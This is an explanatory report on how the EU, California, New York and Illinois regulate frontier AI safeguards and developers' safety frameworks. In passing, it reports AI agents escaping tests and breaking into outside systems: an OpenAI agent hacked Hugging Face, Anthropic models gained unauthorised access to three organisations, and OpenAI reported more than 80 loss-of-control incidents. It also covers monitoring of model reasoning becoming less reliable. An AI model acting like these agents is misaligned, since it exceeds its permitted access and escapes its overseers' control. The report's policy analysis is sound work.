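Reviews of single frameworks are less systematic but address safeguards more directly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, praised OpenAI for taking more account of a misaligned model inside the company, but criticised the sections on safeguards because they generally didn't say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The review of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework called it better than the previous version, mainly because of the higher security level and a new set of capability levels to track. It described the new section on governance as thin and said the company still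 relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Did the laws make frameworks more specific?

The frameworks came before the laws. METR proposed them in 2023, and twelve developers had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

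The laws led companies to write new documents. Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it published the framework because the law required one. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it needs under the Code.

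The law's influence on OpenAI's framework is easy to see in the procedures. The company promises to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, as SB 53 requires, and to assess the framework at least every 12 months. It now has tiers for loss of control as well as for weapons and cyberattacks, although it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI says its approach to harmful manipulation is at an early stage, and it gives no tiers for that risk.

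The laws have had much less visible effect on the safeguards. OpenAI's new framework describes security controls in some detail, such as encrypting model weights and requiring several people to approve access to them, but its section on preventing misuse promises "appropriate" measures without naming any for a given tier. Anthropic's voluntary policy became less specific about future safeguards less than two months after SB 53 took effect, while Google DeepMind's security standard became more demanding that April. Because the changes went in both directions, there is little sign that the laws pushed companies to specify safeguards earlier or more precisely.

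There is also no good evidence that the laws caused Anthropic to retreat from fixed requirements. The company had been replacing them with looser ones since October 2024, before California introduced SB 53, and the reasons it gave were competition and the limits of prediction. A company that must obey its own framework has a reason to write less in it, but the timing fits Anthropic's explanation at least as well.

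A clearer effect is that companies now keep their most ambitious promises separate from their legal ones. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it will use other documents to address legal requirements that are stricter or different. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's legal framework describes its highest tiers for weapons and cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical levels, but omits the instruction to halt development.

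This could matter in court, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has told California which document that is. If OpenAI ignored the instruction to halt, the Attorney General would have to argue that the Preparedness Framework was part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, perhaps by citing the company's statement that the two "together describe" its practices. The ban on misleading statements might also apply. In Europe, the AI Office receives OpenAI's full framework, which should describe the safeguards for each tier that are missing from the public summary.

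## Can regulators find out whether the safeguards are adequate?

The European AI Office has the power to test a model and its safeguards itself, but it has only a few dozen people to do so, and its known enforcement so far consists of written questions. California and New York can check whether a company has kept its own promises, but they have little power to judge whether those promises were adequate. Independent auditors could provide some of the missing scrutiny. Illinois requires developers to use them from 2027, while California has only made such audits possible.

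### Following a framework and having a good one

A regulator can check compliance by using the company's records to compare what the developer did with what its framework requires. To judge adequacy, the regulator has to decide whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough, regardless of what the framework requires. That takes access to the model, people who know how to attack it, and a view on how much risk is too much.

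Suppose a developer's framework promises a filter that stops 95% of attacks in the developer's own tests, and the filter stops 96%. A government team then attacks the same filter with newer methods and gets through 30% of the time. The developer has still complied, but the filter may well be inadequate.

The AI Office can compare a signatory's conduct with its framework, and Article 55 also lets it ask whether the company has properly assessed and mitigated the risk. The attorneys general of California and New York can enforce only compliance and the ban on misleading statements. New York's new AI office, DIGIT, can probably require a developer to describe the filter in more detail, but not to improve it.

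### What the AI Office can demand

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the Office's powers began, the Office would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

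Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* how the powers that took effect on 2 August build on one another. Article 91 lets the EU AI Office demand technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance. If that evidence isn't enough, or if the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then ask for better safeguards or restrict the model's sale.

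The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stan notes that refusing to answer an information request can itself lead to a fine, though the Commission would first send another request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that officials may also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

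In the filter example, the Office could therefore send in its own attackers and discover the 30% failure rate. It would still have to interpret their findings, which requires judgments that testing can't settle. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so the testers couldn't tell whether it could do it. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have completed the task.

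How a company counts refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. With a threshold at 50%, the model needs stronger safeguards only under the first method. OpenAI uses the cautious method, which Martino Lena calls defensible. But she objects that OpenAI's report presents the choice as a technical detail, so a regulator reading several companies' reports could easily miss that one had counted refusals differently.

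OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Evaluators could measure how often the monitoring misses something. Someone would still have to decide how far to rely on a model's good behaviour when the methods for checking it are getting worse, and so far OpenAI has made that decision.

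### The first requests, and perhaps a first case

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them not as simple as the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

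Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Office was asking how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

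These questions are sensible and go beyond checking that a company has followed its own document. But none of the subjects Virkkunen listed concerns the next capability threshold, so the Office would learn how a developer protects its current models without learning whether the safeguards for that threshold are on schedule.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two events from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story. Virkkunen's description of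 these requests, which covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, closely matches her account of the August ones, so they may well be the same letters.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Office might open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip into January (relayed in Faisal (2026), *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission moved at a similar speed under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year, as Christoph recalls. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

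Any case would have to show that the Act covers the incidents, which lawyers dispute, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Both companies were running tests, and the Act exempts models still in pre-market research. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, calls this exemption a structural gap.

OpenAI's test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The objection is weaker for Sol, which was already OpenAI's flagship and would be hard to describe as a mere research project. The Commission could also argue that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. But if it lost on the unreleased model, the Office would have little power to check safeguards in the months before a developer launches a dangerous model it already has.

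### Did Brussels learn of the incident from a blog post?

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, 12 days before the AI Office's powers began. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post" and called on the Office to be more active (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said Europe had responded with silence.

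Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before going public and would send more information (Foo (2026)). One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to the version of the story that Euronext carried. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

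Both accounts can be true. Providers have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, not to Parliament, so Benifei may have read the news on OpenAI's website when officials already knew. On the evidence available, the complaint is wrong about the Commission. But the officials didn't say how much notice they received. A warning the evening before an announcement would fit their description but would hardly help anyone trying to protect other companies.

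OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, more than a month after the announcement. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let training continue. If so, staff had a warning about two months before the public heard of any incident. A duty to report serious incidents might not have covered that warning, because nothing serious had happened yet.

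Regulators need other ways to learn of such warnings. In July 2025, the experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and the Commission opened one as its enforcement powers began. It also opened separate complaints tools for the public and for businesses that build on general-purpose models. An employee who had seen the abnormal communications in May could now report them confidentially to the Commission.

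### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's "evaluation unit" had 36 staff. A year earlier, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the experts behind the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

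The figures of 36 and 100 may not refer to the same unit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's count of 145 staff in the Office's six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Neither team has 36 people, but "evaluation" sounds more like AI safety, so the fairer comparison is 38 people against the recommended 100. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a similar New York Times figure of about 40 people in the AI safety unit.

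If the systemic-risk duties apply to 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit's 38 staff amount to between two and eight people per provider. That is probably enough to read the companies' documents, but testing their safeguards would take much more staff time. Suppose 10 providers each release four models a year, and the Office wants to spend 200 hours per model attacking the safeguards for each of the Code's four risks. That would take 32,000 hours a year, or 20 people working full time at 1,600 hours each, not counting the time needed to read frameworks and investigate incidents.

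The Office can save time by concentrating on the few most capable developers, as Touzet recommends, and by hiring outside experts. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. McNeil describes the expansion as already under way, but the official who spoke to Soares said it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if every new post went to AI safety, the unit would have 76 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

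More posts won't help much unless the Commission can fill them with people who know how to test a frontier model. The Code's drafters pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Institute approached candidates directly, sometimes in California, paid well above normal government salaries and hired quickly. The drafters warned that if the Commission kept its usual procedures, many of the best people would go to London instead.

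### What California finds out

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model or reject a safeguard. The office relies on developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from internal use, and must take both largely on trust.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can fall outside the reporting duty. Most parts of the definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining provision covers a model that deceives its developer, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

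OpenAI could argue that none of these applied. California could reply that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception, and that a model escaping its developer's controls had clearly increased the risk. That reply is plausible, but a state shouldn't have to depend on it to learn of the next such event. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

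The Attorney General can't sue over a broken promise until someone, often an employee, reveals it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation of a breach came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required.

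The Midas Project said OpenAI lacked safeguards against misalignment, which would protect against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had other protections in place, including safety training, automated monitoring, and restricting advanced capabilities to trusted users. Those mainly address misuse by customers.

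OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

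Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

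The last point is the strongest because OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, so anyone preparing safeguards from the published framework alone could have reached a different conclusion about what to build. A court might still find OpenAI's reading reasonable, so this doesn't prove a violation.

The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public case or other outcome. The office may have closed an investigation without announcing it, may still be investigating, or may never have opened one.

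Even a successful lawsuit would have established only what OpenAI had promised, and the court would not have had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was safe enough without the extra protections. A similar complaint would be harder to bring today because OpenAI has since published a separate framework for SB 53 that does not tie its risk tiers to particular safeguards against misuse.

### New York's portal and research centre

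New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A state spokesperson said New York could act against companies that failed to register, but declined to say how.

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Governor Hochul launched on the same day, could do more than the portal to reveal weak safeguards. The centre will independently evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It is at the state university's Binghamton campus and has $55 million in donations and state capital funding.

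This could give New York a group of technical experts who can say publicly that a framework is weak, which California lacks. But the RAISE Act doesn't let the state demand access to a model, as European regulators can, so the centre will probably need a company's permission to test anything the company hasn't released. If the centre concluded that a filter was inadequate, the state could publicise the finding but probably couldn't make the company replace the filter.

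### Checks by outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators could help regulators that have too few experts of their own. The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess a model with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searches early for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption could matter a lot while few organisations can do the work.

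The AI Office has been trying to define who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Office held on evaluators' skills and independence. The Office also used the Commission's *Call for participants* to seek experts' advice on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

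Voluntary access is unreliable. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, yet a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena mentions the episode to show how much depends on a company's own decisions. An evaluator with access to one model but not the next can't tell a regulator whether safeguards are keeping up.

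Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Chip Dispatch, its requirements are similar to those of the California and New York laws, but it also mandates independent audits of safety compliance. Huxiu describes the audits as annual and notes that the law also covers a model's development. A compliance audit should make it much harder for a company to skip a promised test unnoticed. But the auditor needn't judge whether the promise was strict enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

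California's legislature has passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. Moses (2026) describes both in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for risk. The criteria for recognising them are due by 1 May 2027. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and to follow rules on their independence and reports.

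| Scheme | Does a developer have to take part? | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluations under the EU Code | Yes, with exceptions, if it has signed the voluntary Code | August 2025, with fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The law takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| California SB 813 | No | Recognition criteria are due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | 2029 |

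SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. A good result could help the developer show that it had been careful, but a bad one might help the person suing. Developers with weak safeguards therefore have less reason to volunteer than those with strong ones, even though their models need the scrutiny most. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws and to consider making verification compulsory.

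## How quickly are the delegated rules revised?

Developers can rewrite their frameworks in days, and Anthropic changed its policy at least four times between February and July 2026. The other delegated rules change much more slowly. The experts who drafted the EU's Code suggested reviewing it about every two years, and California's officials will recommend changes to SB 53 once a year. Without waiting for those recommendations, California lawmakers introduced two bills less than a year after SB 53 took effect. The bills would write some of the developers' choices into statute or hand them to state officials.

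### How long each revision takes

The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter finished it nine months after the Commission appointed them. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they asked the Commission to publish, alongside the Code, a procedure for updating the chapter. They suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, so that companies would know when to expect new rules. They said these reviews could be less thorough than the original drafting, and that an emergency update could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases".

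The Commission does not have to follow this advice, but if it keeps to the suggested interval, the first review will fall around July 2027. Meanwhile it has issued guidance, such as its October 2026 explanation of how companies should assign responsibility for risk. Officials can publish guidance quickly, but it can only interpret the Code. For example, guidance could explain what "sufficiently robust" means, but could not add a fifth risk that every signatory must assess.

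SB 53 requires each large developer to review its framework every year. From 2027, it also requires California's Department of Technology to report every year on whether to update the definitions that determine which companies and models the law covers. The Carnegie Endowment gives an example of why the definitions might need updating. In October 2025, DeepSeek's latest models were below the state's computing power threshold, although US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

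Europe's lower threshold may instead cover too many models. The Code's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, compared with the handful it covered when the Act passed.

Only the legislature can act on the Department of Technology's recommendations, and California's laws usually take effect the January after they pass, as Moses notes. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest.

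New York's DIGIT office could move faster because it can write disclosure rules without a new statute, but its visible steps so far have been administrative. Senator Gounardes's bill would give the office until July 2028 to write minimum standards.

Developers release models much more often than the delegated rules are revised. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and at least two models in between, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is roughly one model every ten weeks. The table shows how many models OpenAI would release at that pace while each rule was being written or revised.

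| Rule | Time needed | OpenAI releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | 6 years on average | About 31 |
| EU Code, between reviews | 2 years, if the Commission follows the drafters' advice | About 10 |
| SB 53's definitions | 1 year from recommendation to new law | About 5 |
| EU Code, first version | 9 months | About 4 |
| Developer framework | Days, with a review at least once a year | None, if the developer acts at once |

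The speed at which models cross risk thresholds is a better measure of the problem than the number of releases, which exaggerates it because many new models bring no new danger. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model at the "High" level for cyberattacks, and Astra reached the "Critical" level about seven months later. A regulator who reviewed the rules each January would have found no OpenAI model at the High level in 2026 and one at the Critical level in 2027. This example covers only one type of danger at one company, but it shows that a yearly review can miss the whole period in which safeguards need to be built.

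A company that can revise its framework quickly may still leave gaps in it. OpenAI did not specify the safeguards for its Critical level until it thought a model might have reached that level, and some of Anthropic's revisions loosened its policy.

### The September order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* told the agency to consider whether four measures were feasible and likely to work:

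- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- having outsiders verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the losses of control that large developers had recently reported.

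Newsom's order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly. The order didn't impose any of the four measures on developers, because doing so would take new legislation.

The agency's report, published on 18 November, went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's announcement, it proposed that "the state, not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

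Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, describes the proposals in more detail. The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

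The report also suggests that state officials, rather than developers, could choose each company's evaluator. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers would keep working with them. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise.

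Applying the standards to all developers answers Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but it fits less well with his complaint about strict standards for basic uses. Much will depend on what the standards contain. The report recommends that they refer to national and international standards, but existing general standards don't specify how strong a safeguard must be, so California would still have to decide that itself or ask another body to.

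### What AB 1 and SB 27 would change

Lawmakers introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that the bills implement the November recommendations and in places go beyond them. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring both.

AB 1 would amend SB 53 to require frontier developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Large developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover losses of control like those of summer 2026.

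The bill would also change which companies the law covers. Mowshowitz reports that it would lower the computing power threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's. The heaviest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so a company with a large research budget and few sales could no longer avoid them. The spending test makes the lower threshold less likely to burden hundreds of small developers, though they would still have some duties.

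SB 27, introduced by Senator Josh Becker, is more ambitious. According to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, it would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making AI more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the deployment of models and require companies to do more research into the models' risks. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would limit the share of computing power spent on AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research.

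The bills would put some duties in statute, but other people would still supply much of their content.

| Subject | SB 53 now | Proposed change | Who would supply the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The developer describes its approach | AB 1 requires one before internal use and release | The developer, with evaluators checking at large companies |
| Outside evaluation | The developer describes how it uses third parties | AB 1 makes it compulsory for large developers | Evaluators assigned by the state |
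| Emergencies | The state has no power to intervene | AB 1 allows emergency orders | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Computing power for AI research | No limit | SB 27 sets limits | State officials, who could move the limits over time |
| Type and strength of safeguards | The developer's framework | Little apparent change | Mainly the developer |

The last row matters most for an engineer. Bauer-Kahan's office promises "substantive requirements", but its summary of AB 1 mentions no particular filter, maximum failure rate or security level. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a filter lets through 30% of attacks, although the developer promised in its framework that only 5% would get through. The state would learn of this much sooner than it would now. But the summary describes emergency orders as a way to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one, so a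 weak filter that had not yet led to an incident might not justify an order.

SB 27 could delay the dangerous capability, whereas most of the rules discussed so far try to get safeguards finished sooner. In the earlier hypothetical example, the safeguard needed 16 months and the capability was 12 months away. If limits on AI research slowed progress by a quarter, the capability would also take 16 months, so the two would arrive together. That would work only if the developer used the time to prepare the safeguard, which may be why the bill also sets a minimum for safety spending.

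A limit on the share of computing power used for AI research could be easy to outgrow. If a developer with 500,000 chips could use no more than 20% of them for research, it would have 100,000 available, and doubling its total would raise that to 200,000. Mowshowitz reports that the commentator known as Roon likes AB 1 but has doubts about SB 27 because of these fractional limits.

Neither bill is likely to take effect soon. The main part of the legislative session begins on 4 January 2027, and a law passed that year would normally apply from January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Lawmakers could make it apply sooner with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

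### Did SB 53 supply the evidence for a stronger law?

SB 53's supporters can argue that the law is working as its designers intended. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that mandatory, standardised reporting was needed to give the government and the public timely information, and that smaller companies' models might one day require more legislation. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. On this account, California first required disclosure, learned where it fell short, and is now adding verification.

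The September order partly supports this account. One of its four proposals is to verify the documents SB 53 requires, and without that law auditors would have no standard set of documents to check.

But the summer's incidents explain the timing better. In the order, Newsom cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had broken through companies' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. When he announced the November report, he cited dozens of cases in which models had escaped test environments. He did not trace any of this to a filing under SB 53.

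Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, had to be reported under SB 53. Much of what the public knows about them therefore comes from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how incomplete those disclosures were. Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the subpoena-backed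 investigation uncovered more than 50 undisclosed incidents.

The claims that Xinhua describes also rest on older laws, namely California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. Eighty violations by each would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. He is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 has no comparable provision for court orders. OpenAI says the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

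Lawmakers had also considered many of the November proposals before they had a year of company filings as evidence. SB 1047 included audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The incidents seem to have made such measures politically easier to require.

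The filings may have influenced officials in ways that outsiders cannot see. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal risk from the state's public records law, and the Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives both, while preparing its November report.

Still, the public evidence favours the view that incidents forced the change. SB 53 gave lawmakers a structure to amend, and its narrow reporting duty left an obvious gap. But its frameworks and reports do not appear to have given lawmakers the warning its designers hoped for, at least not in time to act before the incidents.

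### Arguments over state-set rules

Some AI companies now support more government control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but outlines legislation for leading developers. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

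The proposed wait would give evaluators about one release cycle, based on OpenAI's average interval between releases in 2026, to study a model before it is used to speed up work on its successor. That could be enough time to test existing safeguards, but OpenAI needed longer to prepare its biological safeguards in 2025, and work on the hypothetical 16-month safeguard would have barely begun.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mowshowitz rejects the same criticism of the California bills because their main restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so the burden would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is a good answer to the claim that the bills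 would crush small companies, but it is less convincing for a developer just above the spending threshold, which would face the same duties as a much richer competitor.

A more practical objection is that officials may set the limits badly. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That is a reason to accept the risk of poor implementation, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. California would need people who can judge how quickly AI research should proceed, who are at least as hard to hire as the testers Europe lacks.

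Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favour of SB 27, thinks leaving the decisions to companies is worse. He says companies mostly don't follow basic safety practices that already exist, because none of them can spare the time or risk falling behind. If so, better information about safeguards won't be enough to get them built, since companies already know what to do. A rule that applied to all of them would reduce the disadvantage of acting first.

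### Could the federal government override the states?

Congress could override the laws of California, New York and Illinois with one national standard, which is called pre-emption. That standard could be a floor, which would let states require more, or a ceiling, which would prevent them from doing so. Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's new proposals or treat them as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

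White notes that Congress seems unable to agree on AI legislation. The executive branch has gone to the courts instead. Moses reports that the Justice Department's AI litigation task force is targeting laws including California's, and also expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement. A lawsuit could delay or overturn AB 1 or SB 27, but the government would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicted with the Constitution or existing federal law.

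Whether a federal standard is a floor or a ceiling would also determine how quickly anyone could revise the rules. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the federal standard, partly because the bill lacked verification, and quoted Newsom's remark that it "does a little, not enough". If Congress had made SB 53 a national ceiling that month, California would now have to wait for Congress to amend the law before it could require embedded evaluators or faster incident reports.
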